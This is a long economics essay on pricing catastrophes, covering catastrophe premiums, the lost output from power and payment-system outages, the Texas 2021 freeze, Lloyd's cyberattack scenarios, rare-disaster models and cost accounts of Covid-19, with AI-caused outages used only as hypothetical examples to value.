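For an event that kills 200,000 people, a factor of ten has the same effect as an α of 1.19. Unlike α, though, a fixed factor applies just as much to an accident that kills one person, so it makes firms spend more on safety in general without favouring the prevention of large accidents. It becomes a catastrophe premium only if the regulator raises it for larger events.

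US agencies use standard cost-benefit analysis for their major rules, so they apply no such premium. In 1975, however, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones that did less harm overall. Most later surveys suggest the opposite.

The Commission may still have been right about politics. A single accident with 300 deaths gets weeks of news coverage and perhaps an official inquiry, while 300 separate road deaths get little of either. Rheinberger and Treich cite Sunstein's argument that rich countries spend too much on unlikely dangers because politicians respond to public fear. They also cite Posner's observation that governments respond far less to catastrophic risks than to common ones. Both could be true, since people tend to exaggerate the risk of rare events they have seen on the news, such as plane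 crashes, and to ignore events that have never happened.

### A sensitivity test for AI

Neither the surveys nor the regulators provide an α that an analyst could defend for an AI catastrophe. The next table applies three values of α to the earlier example of an $8 billion policy that reduces the chance of an event that would kill 200,000 people.

| α | Where the value comes from | Value of the policy |
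|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Rheinberger's survey on road accidents | $4.8 billion |
| 1 | Standard cost-benefit analysis | $11.2 billion |
| 2 | An FN line with a slope of −2 | $1.5 quadrillion |

In the bottom row, a policy that saves an expected 1,000 lives is worth about 50 years of American output. Regulators draw FN lines to decide which plants may operate, so the lines should not be used to set budgets. The top row's value is smaller but hardly better supported, because it applies a figure from road accidents with one to six deaths a year to an event with 200,000 deaths.

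An analyst should therefore count each death once in the main estimate and show other values of α in a sensitivity test. It also helps to report the lowest α at which the policy is worth its cost. Here that is about 0.95, so anyone who thinks deaths in one accident are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths can support the policy, but someone who trusts the road survey would reject it. If the policy cost $20 billion, it would pass only with an α above about 1.06, and the analyst should say that support for it then depends on the premium for large accidents.

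## Valuing days of lost output when infrastructure fails

When an attack on a power grid or a payment system kills few people, most of its cost is lost output, which is Y in the benefit formula. Economists estimate Y in several ways, and the results for the same event can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose an AI system breaks into the control rooms of American power stations and cuts off electricity to a third of the country for ten days, and the economy then recovers fully. A permanent fall in consumption would need a different valuation method.

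### Daily GDP

The quickest estimate uses three numbers:

**lost output = daily GDP × share disabled × duration**

American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, or about $82 billion a day. Losing a third of that output for ten days would cost $274 billion.

Power rarely comes back everywhere at once. If half the area got it back after four days and the other half after ten, the average would be seven days without power, or seven "outage-days", and the estimate would fall to $192 billion.

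The share of output disabled is the hardest input to estimate. Electricity sales are only about 2% of American GDP, and an analyst who used that share would price the blackout at around $5 billion. That is far too low, because most other work stops when the power does. The full third is probably too high for the area itself, since hospitals and data centres have generators and some people can work without power, but it leaves out losses at factories elsewhere that run short of parts.

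The length of an outage can also be a poor guide to its cost. A two-month blackout in central Auckland in 1998 cost $56 million, while a two-minute outage in Taiwan the year before cost $11 million, mostly because of one plastics factory. Both figures come from *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) by Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

### The value of lost load

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to users of each unit of electricity they don't receive. Economists usually state it per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is about what an average American home uses in a month. The value of lost load is far higher than the price of electricity. In a two-week blackout that Lloyd's modelled, power companies would lose $1.15 billion in sales, while their customers would lose $60.9 billion, or 53 times as much.

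Americans use about 4 billion MWh a year, so the ten-day example cuts off about 36.5 million MWh. The analyst multiplies this by a value per MWh, and published values differ widely. Golding, Kumar and Mertens calculated the output per MWh of Texas firms in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*. Lloyd's took its values from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed electricity users in Texas, where ERCOT runs the grid.

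| Source of the value | Average per MWh | Price of the ten-day blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Golding and colleagues, from 2019 data | $4,400 | $159 billion |
| Lloyd's, in 2015 dollars | $6,200 | $226 billion |
| Brattle, for a one-hour outage | $35,000 | $1.3 trillion |

American prices have risen by roughly a third since 2015, so the Lloyd's value would give about $300 billion today, close to the $274 billion from daily GDP. The agreement is not surprising. Dividing American GDP by American electricity use gives $7,500 per MWh, and using that as the value of lost load would give exactly $274 billion again.

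Brattle's value is for a one-hour outage, and applying it to ten days wrongly makes the blackout cost more than four times what the area would have produced in that time. Small businesses also push the one-hour value up. A shop that uses 5 kilowatt-hours in an hour and loses $1,000 of sales has a value of lost load of $200,000 per MWh. Sergici explains in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* that small firms reported only moderate losses per outage, but their losses per MWh are very large because they use so little electricity. The Texas regulator's staff wanted to give these firms less weight and proposed $30,000 per MWh, but according to Utility Dive the commissioners were comfortable with the higher figure.

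For firms, each further hour without power tends to cost less than the one before. In the Austrian figures, shops and wholesalers lose an average of $81,000 per MWh in a four-hour outage and $37,000 per MWh in a 48-hour one. The household figure rises from $1,700 to $2,200 per MWh, presumably because food spoils and homes get cold.

Surveys rarely cover outages longer than 48 hours, so Lloyd's applied the 48-hour values to blackouts lasting weeks. A lost-load estimate for a ten-day blackout made this way is the two-day estimate multiplied by five. The best-known American tool, the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is for local outages of up to 24 hours, according to T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025). The lab released a new version in February 2026, after surveys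 covering 30 service territories, and has a separate tool for longer outages.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021 a severe freeze stopped power stations, gas wells and wind turbines across Texas, and more than 11 million people lost power. The grid operator cut off an average of about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 MWh. Golding and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas valued the lost electricity at $6,733 per MWh for firms and $117.60 per MWh for households, for a total of $4.3 billion. They also report early estimates that put the whole economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion, or 19 to 30 times as much.

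Part of the gap comes from the household value of $117.60 per MWh, or about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to what people pay for electricity on an ordinary day. At that value, a family that would have used 40 kilowatt-hours a day loses $14 by going three days without heat in a freeze. Most families would have paid far more to keep the heating on. If Brattle's one-hour value held for the whole outage, the same lost electricity would be worth about $35 billion.

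The rest of the gap arises because the larger estimates include damage to homes and businesses, and the cold would have burst some pipes even if the power had stayed on. Nobody has cleanly separated the damage caused by the outage from the damage caused by the cold. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021), disaster modeller Chuck Watson estimated the losses at up to $90 billion and thought preventive measures could have avoided about 90% of them. If he is right, failing equipment did much more of the damage than the cold itself, and $4.3 billion is a very low estimate of the outage's cost.

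The lost-load estimate also leaves out deaths. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) reports at least 210, while Golding and colleagues counted at least 111. At the HHS value of $14.1 million per death, 210 deaths come to about $3 billion, which would raise the lost-load estimate by more than two thirds.

Golding and colleagues assume such a freeze happens about once a decade, so they would spend up to $430 million a year on prevention. If the loss were $80 billion, the limit would be $8 billion a year. The choice of loss estimate doesn't affect the measures they examined, since protecting new oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year, and equipping every gas-fired power station would cost up to $95 million once. But a measure costing $2 billion a year would be justified only under the higher estimate.

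### Suppliers and customers

Daily GDP and lost load measure losses only within the blackout. Input-output models, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, also estimate losses outside it, using tables of how much each industry buys from every other.

Firms without power stop ordering supplies. Suppose those in the blacked-out area normally buy $70 billion of goods and services from the rest of the country in ten days. Suppose too that each dollar of sales in the rest of the country pays for 60 cents of wages and profits and 40 cents of inputs from other firms there. The lost orders then pass from supplier to supplier:

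| Round | Lost sales | Lost wages and profits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers | $70 billion | $42 billion |
| Their suppliers | $28 billion | $17 billion |
| The next suppliers back | $11 billion | $7 billion |
| All earlier stages | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | $117 billion | $70 billion |

Total lost sales are 70 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or $117 billion, but only the $70 billion of wages and profits counts towards GDP. Adding up the lost sales instead would count the same steel once when the mill sold it and again inside the finished machine. With many industries, the 0.4 becomes a table of coefficients, A, and the calculation becomes:

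**x = (I − A)⁻¹ d**

Here d lists the orders each industry loses directly, x lists each industry's total lost sales, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Firms outside the blacked-out area lose output too if they buy from firms inside it. Suppose a tenth of production in the rest of the country, worth $5.5 billion a day, depends on parts from the area. If firms hold a week's stock, they stop for the last three of the ten days and lose $16 billion. If they hold none, they stop for all ten days and lose $55 billion. The main report, *Business Blackout* (2015) by Lloyd's, makes the same point about firms that use "just-in-time" delivery and keep little stock.

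If firms hold a week's stock, the total is $360 billion: $274 billion in the blacked-out area, $70 billion among its suppliers and $16 billion among its customers. This assumes that no firm is both short of parts and short of orders, since such a firm's lost output would be counted twice.

An input-output model assumes that making each product takes a fixed mix of inputs. If a car needs four tyres and the tyre factory has no power, the carmaker in the model cannot buy tyres elsewhere. That is reasonable for the first few days, but over several weeks the model overstates the losses, because buyers find other suppliers and suppliers find other buyers.

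### Prices and substitution

General-equilibrium models allow for this switching. When tyres become scarce, their price rises, so other factories make more of them and some buyers put off their purchases. The analyst has to choose a value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another and is zero in the fixed recipe.

Suppose a firm spends 2% of its costs on electricity and loses half its supply. A common production function, scaled so that normal output is 1, gives:

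**output = [0.02 × 0.5^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.98]^(σ/(σ − 1))**

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 (limit of the formula) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 (limit of the formula) | 1.4% |

The loss falls from 50% of output to 2% as σ rises from 0 to 0.5. Economists often estimate σ from yearly data, which reflect changes that firms had months to make, such as buying gas ovens. A bakery that loses power can't replace its electric ovens overnight. A general-equilibrium model with ordinary elasticities will therefore understate the losses from a ten-day blackout, perhaps badly. With elasticities near zero, it gives much the same result as an input-output model.

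### Backup and catch-up

Firms can also keep some production going during an outage and make up some of the rest afterwards. A simple correction is:

**net loss = gross loss × (1 − share kept going) × (1 − share made up later)**

If generators and other backups kept 20% of the blacked-out area's production going, and firms later made up 30% of the lost production, the gross loss of $274 billion would fall to $153 billion. The analyst should then add the cost of overtime and generator fuel. She should also check whether the gross figure came from a lost-load survey, because respondents may already have allowed for their own generators.

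On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure gives some idea of how much losses from an outage vary by industry. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The six airlines lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days of revenue, while the 130 manufacturers lost $36 million, or less than six minutes of revenue. Manufacturers probably relied less on the affected machines, and they can often make up lost work later, whereas an airline can't later sell the seats on a cancelled flight.

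The $5.4 billion total is probably a lower bound. Parametrix's fuller analysis, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), notes that the total excludes effects on other companies that depend on these firms. It also excludes smaller businesses and foreign ones. Parametrix used its own loss model, which outsiders can't check, and the company sells insurance against this kind of failure.

Insurance payments are an even worse guide to the total. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, and Gorelick (2024) reported that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most of it to be uninsured. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers would pay $21.4 billion of a $243 billion loss, or about 9%.

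### A cyberattack on the grid

*Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge, is useful because it estimates the cost of one attack in more than one way. In its scenario, hired programmers spend months getting malicious software into power-station control rooms in the north-eastern United States. They then destroy or damage 50 generators and cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. In the mildest version, engineers restore power to 90% of the area within two weeks. In the most extreme, the attackers hit 100 generators and restoring power takes four weeks.

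The next table adds a daily-GDP estimate to the two in the report, using the region's GDP of $4.97 trillion a year.

| | Mildest | Middle | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage-days | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Daily GDP × outage-days | $51 billion | $110 billion | $188 billion |
| Value of lost load | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Loss of GDP over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

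Daily GDP and lost load again give similar answers. The bottom row is four to five times as large as the lost-load figures and comes from a model of the whole economy by the firm Oxford Economics. The researchers assumed that the area exports nothing during the outage and that its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. The area has 29.5% of the American population, so over a quarter of about 91 days, national consumption falls by:

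0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5 = 0.61%

The calculation for labour productivity is the same. The researchers also assumed that confidence would fall by 5% in the mildest version and 20% in the most extreme. In the results, GDP returns to its normal path before the end of the third year.

In the $18 trillion economy of 2015, 0.61% of one quarter's output was about $27 billion. Most of the $243 billion must therefore come from knock-on effects and the assumed loss of confidence, which is the hardest input to check. Lloyd's argues that indirect losses grow faster than the length of the outage, because during a long one some businesses move away and foreign investors go elsewhere. This is plausible for a month-long blackout. If two weeks without power seems unlikely to discourage investors for years, a figure nearer to $61 billion is more reasonable.

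Adding the $61 billion to the $243 billion would double-count the sales that businesses lose during the outage. But the lost-load figure also includes $7.5 billion for households, most of which would not appear in GDP.

The attackers in the scenario are people, and Lloyd's published it long before AI agents doing such work became a common worry. An AI system that could do the programmers' job would make the attack more likely, but it would raise the attack's cost only if it damaged more generators or slowed the repairs.

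### An attack on payments

In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge priced a cyberattack on a major payment system. According to Lloyd's (2023), it would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, equal to about twelve days of world output. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by probability:

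| Version | Stated probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9.5 trillion (implied) | $48 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion |

The headline figure is much closer to the mildest version, which accounts for 84% of the total probability, than to the worst case. The $140 billion figure matters more for a decision about prevention because it already includes the chance that no attack happens.

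It isn't clear whether the $140 billion covers one year or five. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also calls the 3.32% version a "1 in 30-year" event, which implies a chance of about 3.3% a year. Its methodology page also says that the expected loss is also known as the "average annual loss". Removing the risk completely is worth about $28 billion a year to the world if the probabilities cover five years, or $140 billion a year if they are yearly.

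The probabilities are also guesses. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, Lloyd's acknowledges that the attacks it describes "have never been seen". An analyst can use the loss estimates with some caution but should replace the probabilities with her own range.

### When an AI service fails

A failure at a company that supplies AI could also stop its customers' production, even if nothing else is attacked. The daily-GDP method can value this loss with an added term for how much each customer's output falls.

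Suppose firms producing a fifth of American output rely on one AI provider, which fails for three days. If staff can do the work by hand and the firms' output falls by only 5%, the failure costs about $2.5 billion. If the firms no longer employ anyone who can do the work and their output falls by half, it costs $25 billion. The provider's own revenue would be a poor guide to either figure, just as electricity sales are a poor guide to the cost of a blackout.

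Such an estimate can go out of date quickly. A bank that adopted an AI system last month can probably go back to its old procedures, but in five years it may have nobody who remembers them.

### What GDP leaves out

None of the output methods count deaths, which belong in N rather than Y. In the Texas freeze, about 19 people died for every million who lost power, based on Donald's death toll and the figure of 11 million people without power. At that rate, the ten-day blackout of a third of the United States would kill about 2,200 people, which adds $30 billion at the HHS value. The true number could be much higher, since ten days is over three times as long as the Texas outage, or lower, since part of the Texas toll came from the cold.

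GDP also leaves out unpaid work. During a blackout, people queue for water, look after children whose schools have closed and carry meals up the stairs to elderly relatives. If 85 million adults each spent two extra hours a day on such tasks for ten days, their time would be worth about $42 billion at the median wage of $24.43 an hour. Their spending on candles, bottled water and generator fuel would add to GDP, even though they would have preferred not to need these things.

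GDP also leaves out destroyed wealth, but this matters less for cyberattacks than for most disasters. In the mildest Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers would pay $633 million for damaged generators, about 1% of the lost-load estimate. In Texas, by contrast, damage to homes and businesses was a large part of the loss.

Rebuilding can also hide part of the loss because it adds to GDP. Suppose an attack destroys $5 billion of generators and power companies replace them the following year. If the builders would otherwise have been out of work, GDP rises by about $5 billion that year. An analyst who compared GDP over the two years with its normal path would subtract that $5 billion from the cost of the attack. She should instead leave the rebuilding out of Y and add the $5 billion as a cost.

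Counting both lost wealth and lost output can overstate the loss. Suppose a generator is worth $100 million because buyers expect it to earn about that much over its life, after running costs and discounting. If a disaster destroys it and the owner replaces it a year later, the loss is the cost of the replacement plus what customers lose from having less electricity that year. Adding the old generator's earnings for the following thirty years would count the same loss twice, because the new generator will earn them.

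## Lasting collapses, and events that both kill and impoverish

In the ten-day blackout, the economy recovered fully once the power came back. A war, a financial collapse or a bad pandemic can leave a country poorer for decades, and most of the loss may then come after the first year.

After Covid-19 struck, for example, the Congressional Budget Office projected in July 2020 that American GDP would be $1.5 trillion below its pre-pandemic path that year and still about $250 billion below it in 2030. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, added up the yearly gaps and got $7.6 trillion, about five times the first year's loss.

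A gap that never closes costs much more. If it grows with the economy at a rate g, and r is the discount rate:

**present value of a lasting loss = first-year loss ÷ (r − g)**

Suppose output falls by 5% in a $30 trillion economy and the discount rate is 3%.

| What happens next | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|
| Full recovery after one year | $1.5 trillion |
| Half the loss regained after five years, the rest never | $28 trillion |
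| A permanent gap of $1.5 trillion a year | $50 trillion |
| A permanent gap that grows with the economy at 2% a year | $150 trillion |

The same initial fall can cost a hundred times as much if it lasts, so an analyst needs to know how long such collapses usually last.

### Rare disasters

Economists use "rare disasters" to mean deep falls in output or consumption, whatever the cause. Robert Barro and others studied them partly because fear of such collapses could explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds.

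In 2008 Barro and José Ursúa collected GDP figures for 36 countries from 1870 to 2006. According to Martin and Pindyck, Barro and Ursúa found that a country had about a 3.6% chance each year of a fall in GDP of 10% or more, and that these falls averaged 21%. Many of the falls came from three events, the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the sample contains far fewer independent events than falls. The United States had five such falls in 137 years, and the worst was 29%, in 1933.

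Because there are few past collapses to study, Pindyck and Wang (2013), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, estimated the frequency and size of shocks from economic and financial data, including stock returns. In their model, a shock occurs about every 1.4 years and causes an average loss of 4%, so most of their "catastrophes" are closer to ordinary recessions.

The willingness to pay to avoid such events is very large. Pindyck and Wang estimate that people would permanently give up 15% of consumption to eliminate all falls of more than 10%, and 30% to eliminate all falls of more than 5%. Barro's 2009 estimate for avoiding consumption disasters was about 20% of GDP.

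These figures are high because Martin and Pindyck assume that each collapse is permanent, so the losses accumulate. When they adjust Barro and Ursúa's data to include smaller falls, they get a collapse about every 13 years, averaging 12%, or an expected loss of slightly less than 1% a year. The expected loss grows to 17% of consumption after 20 years and 38% after 50 years.

People also dislike the uncertainty. Martin and Pindyck's model includes both effects, and without any pandemics it gives:

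**w = 1 − [1 − λ(η − 1) ÷ (ρ(β + 1 − η))]^(1/(η − 1))**

Here w is the share of consumption people would give up permanently, and λ, the yearly frequency of collapses, is 0.08. The average collapse removes 1/(β + 1) of consumption, where β is 7.3. The discount rate on future total consumption, ρ, is 8%. The curvature of the utility function is η, which Hall and colleagues called γ. When η is 3, w is about 21%.

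The assumption that collapses are permanent is doubtful. Emi Nakamura and colleagues found in 2013 that countries regain about half of the lost GDP on average. If each collapse were half as large, the formula would give about 8% instead of 21%. That calculation ignores the temporary half of the loss, so the right answer is between 8% and 21%, but it suggests that the published figures are too high.

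### Death as a fall in consumption

The world wars appear in these data only as economic collapses. Martin and Pindyck think the deaths in those wars probably reduced welfare by more than the lost consumption did. To compare deaths with lost consumption, they ask how large a fall in a person's consumption would be as bad as her death.

They start from the earlier formula for the VSL, which at a very low risk of death is [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ u′(w). Here w is wealth, and u and v are her utility if she lives and if she dies. They define s as the VSL divided by lifetime wealth or consumption, and take 7 as a typical value. The VSL is then sw, so:

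v(w) = u(w) − s·w·u′(w)

With the standard utility function u(w) = w^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η), the right-hand side becomes u(w) × [1 + s(η − 1)]. A living person whose wealth fell to a fraction ε of its former level would have utility u(w) × ε^(1 − η). Setting the two equal gives:

**ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))**

If s is 7 and η is 2, ε is 1/8, or 0.125. A death is then as bad as an 87.5% fall in one person's consumption. With η at 3, ε is 0.26, and with η at 4 it is 0.36. (The working paper prints 0.27 and 0.42 for these two, which don't follow from its formula.)

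By the same reasoning, an event that kills a fraction φ of the population is equivalent to everyone's consumption falling by the fraction 1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η)).

| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption, η = 2 | The same, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |

Martin and Pindyck match the 5% row to the 1918 influenza, but that is much too high for the United States, where the usual estimate is about 675,000 deaths, or 0.65% of the population. That death rate is equivalent to a fall in consumption of about 4%. If a pandemic killed 5% of Americans today, the equivalent 26% fall in consumption would be about $5 trillion a year, assuming consumption of $56,000 per person.

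For small death tolls, the answer is close to s times φ, and η hardly matters. For large ones, the model gives strange results. With η at 4, killing 80% of Americans comes out as less bad than cutting everyone's consumption by 70%, which would leave each person with about $17,000 a year. Much of the world lives on less than that and doesn't regard it as worse than an 80% chance of death.

The trouble comes from ε. The model treats death as equivalent to living on $7,000 a year when η is 2, and on $20,000 when η is 4. Martin and Pindyck say that most people would much rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die, but at their preferred η of 3, the formula makes living on a quarter slightly worse than death. The model is therefore reasonable for a pandemic that kills a few per cent of people, but not for an event that kills most of them.

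### What avoiding pandemics is worth

Martin and Pindyck consider pandemics that arrive about once in 50 years and kill 4% of the population on average. Avoiding them would be worth permanently giving up around 10% of consumption, or roughly $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. If pandemics came twice as often, and economic collapses followed a more severe pattern based on American data, the figure would be 18%. The 4% again comes from their high estimate of the 1918 death toll. With 0.65% instead, their formulas give about 2% of consumption in the first case.

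A rough check of the 10% figure with the VSL gives a similar answer. A 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 4% of people gives each person a 0.08% yearly risk of dying from it. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is worth $8,000 a year, or 14% of $56,000. Martin and Pindyck's figure is lower mainly because they discount the future heavily, which shrinks a lifetime's consumption to about 12 years' worth.

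Lowering s from 7 to 3 cuts the value of avoiding pandemics roughly in half. The halved value would still be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with a 2018 budget of about $8 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Such values are the most that society would pay to avoid pandemics, and Martin and Pindyck cite studies that put the cost of greatly reducing the risk far lower.

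### Why the values don't add up

About a third of the 10% comes from the risk of economic collapse. A pandemic doesn't reduce survivors' consumption in this model. But people who may be poorer in future give up less by paying a fixed share of their consumption, and the deaths are as bad as a large fall in consumption from an already low level. So each risk raises what people would pay to remove the others.

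Paying to remove several risks has the opposite effect, because each payment leaves less money for the next. Let w_c be the willingness to pay to avoid economic collapses, w_d to avoid deaths from pandemics, and w_c,d to avoid both. Martin and Pindyck's Result 2 is:

**max(w_c, w_d) < w_c,d < w_c + w_d − w_c·w_d**

The upper limit is the total sacrifice if people first give up a share w_c of their consumption and then a share w_d of what is left. Using the inputs for the less risky case, the formulas give 24% for economic collapses, 9.5% for pandemics and 29% for both. The upper limit is 31%, and adding the two separate figures would give 33%.

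Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show how one catastrophe can change the decision about whether to avert another. Suppose two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. With η at 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if they still faced the other. They would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two 40% values.

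If averting each of the two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption, averting either one passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society does best by averting only one, because after people have paid for the first, averting the second is worth 33% of what they have left, which is less than its cost.

The order of decisions matters too. In another example, averting catastrophe A is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A higher score in the table means higher welfare.

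| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst threat first would choose A and never reach the best answer. A government has to compare every combination to find that answer, and ten threats have 1,024 combinations.

Martin and Pindyck also analyzed seven real threats, using inputs they call rough. With η at 2, the values of averting each threat alone add up to 46% of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34%. They would avert five and leave out earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With η at 4, they would avert climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, although averting bioterrorism alone is worth 8% of consumption and costs 3%. These results are too rough to base a biosecurity budget on, since several of the probabilities are guesses, but they show that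 the best set of projects can depend on how much people mind large losses.

### Pricing AI harms one at a time

Suppose one agency estimates what people would pay to avoid AI-assisted pandemics, and another does the same for AI attacks on infrastructure. If each agency ignores the other's threat, its figure will be too low. If each accounts for the other's threat and an official adds the two figures together, the total will be more than people would pay to avoid both.

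The next table shows the second error for two equally valuable projects, using the 2015 paper's formula for consumption losses with η set to 2.

| Value of averting each threat | Sum | True value of averting both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of consumption | 2% | 1.98% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 80% | 57% |

For most real policies the error is negligible. The $8 billion policy in the earlier example costs about 0.04% of a year's American consumption, and an analyst can safely add its benefits to those of a few similar policies. The error matters when an analyst totals the value of removing every AI risk, or when many moderate projects add up to a large share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of threats, where averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. They find that society should avert 17 of them if η is 2, but only six if η is 4. But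 1.5% of American consumption is nearly $300 billion a year, far more than any government spends on AI safety.

Some policies reduce several risks at once. Better protection against the theft of AI models might make both an engineered pandemic and a grid attack less likely. Martin and Pindyck define threats by the policy that averts them. If one measure prevents both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single threat with a combined frequency and a mixture of possible losses. An analyst who values the two harms separately and compares each with the measure's full cost could reject a policy that is worth having.

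### Adding deaths to lost output

When a catastrophe both kills people and reduces output, the main danger is counting the victims' consumption twice. A person's VSL reflects everything she would lose by dying, including her future consumption. If Y includes the whole fall in GDP, that consumption is counted again.

The 200,000 workers in the earlier example together produced $20 billion a year. If each consumed $56,000 a year, their own consumption was $11.2 billion, which the VSL already covers. The other $8.8 billion went to other people through taxes, savings and support for the workers' families, and belongs in Y. Over twenty years, this comes to $176 billion before discounting, and the analyst should add that amount to the value of the deaths instead of the full $400 billion.

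Nobody will know what each victim would have consumed. For a large event, a simpler rule is to measure how much output falls per survivor:

**Y = (output per person before − output per person after) × number of survivors**

Suppose an event kills 5% of Americans and cuts annual output of $29 trillion by 8%, or $2.3 trillion. Output per person falls by only about 3%, because fewer people share what remains. Across the 323 million survivors, that loss comes to about $0.9 trillion a year. The other $1.4 trillion is the share of output that would have gone to the people who died.

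If the dead are mostly pensioners, this rule gives a gain instead of a loss. Few agencies would subtract that gain from the cost of a pandemic, and an analyst who leaves it out should say so.

The rule also works with Martin and Pindyck's method. They assume that a pandemic leaves survivors' consumption unchanged, which was roughly true in 1918 but, as they admit, not true of Covid-19. Suppose an event kills 5% of people and also cuts survivors' consumption by 10%. The deaths are equivalent to a 26% fall in consumption, which leaves 74% of the normal level, and the cut leaves 90% of that. The combined loss is equivalent to a 33% fall, slightly less than the 36% from adding the two.

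### The $16 trillion account of Covid-19

Cutler and Summers made their estimate in October 2020, when about 200,000 Americans had died, and assumed that the pandemic would be largely over within a year. Cutler and Summers, in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, explain each item:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost GDP | CBO's yearly gaps from 2020 to 2030 | $7.6 trillion |
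| Deaths | 625,000 × $7 million | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | A third of 3.2 million severe cases × 35% of $7 million | $2.6 trillion |
| Mental health | 79 million people × $20,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| Total | | $16.1 trillion |

The lost GDP is in 2012 dollars, and Cutler and Summers didn't discount it. Converting it to 2020 prices would raise it by about 14%, while discounting at 3% would lower it by about 9%, so the two omissions nearly cancel out.

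The choice of dollars does distort one well-known figure. Cutler and Summers say that $16 trillion is about 90% of a year's GDP, the share you get by dividing it by 2020 GDP in 2012 dollars. In 2020 prices, GDP was about $21 trillion, which makes the share 77%. *The Economic Cost of COVID-19*, a note from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the more accurate figure of "more than three quarters".

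To forecast the deaths, Cutler and Summers assumed that Covid-19 would keep killing about 5,000 people a week for another year. They added 40% for extra deaths from other causes.

The victims' own consumption causes little double counting here. Even if all 625,000 had worked full-time at the median wage of $51,000, their lost earnings would total about $320 billion over ten years, or 4% of the lost GDP. In fact, nearly three fifths of those who had died by then were 75 or older.

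The lasting-illness item probably overlaps more with lost GDP. People too breathless to work produce less, and if the 35% loss in quality of life includes their lower income, part of the loss is counted twice. The mental-health item has a similar problem. Cutler and Summers list worry about money among the causes of the rise in anxiety and depression, and lost GDP already includes the lost income that people were worrying about.

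A larger problem is that the account uses two different values for a year of life. For mental health, Cutler and Summers value a healthy year at $100,000 and assume that anxiety or depression removes a fifth of it. But their $7 million per death implies around $500,000 a year if the dead had about 14 years left on average. At that value, the mental-health item would be $7.9 trillion, and the total would be about $22 trillion.

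The Institute for Progress's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (April 2022) redid the calculation with newer data. The total was again about $16 trillion (range $10 trillion to $22 trillion), but the items that made it up had changed a great deal.

| Item | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost GDP | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
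| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Lost schooling | Not counted | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Relief spending | Not counted | $1.0–1.9 trillion |

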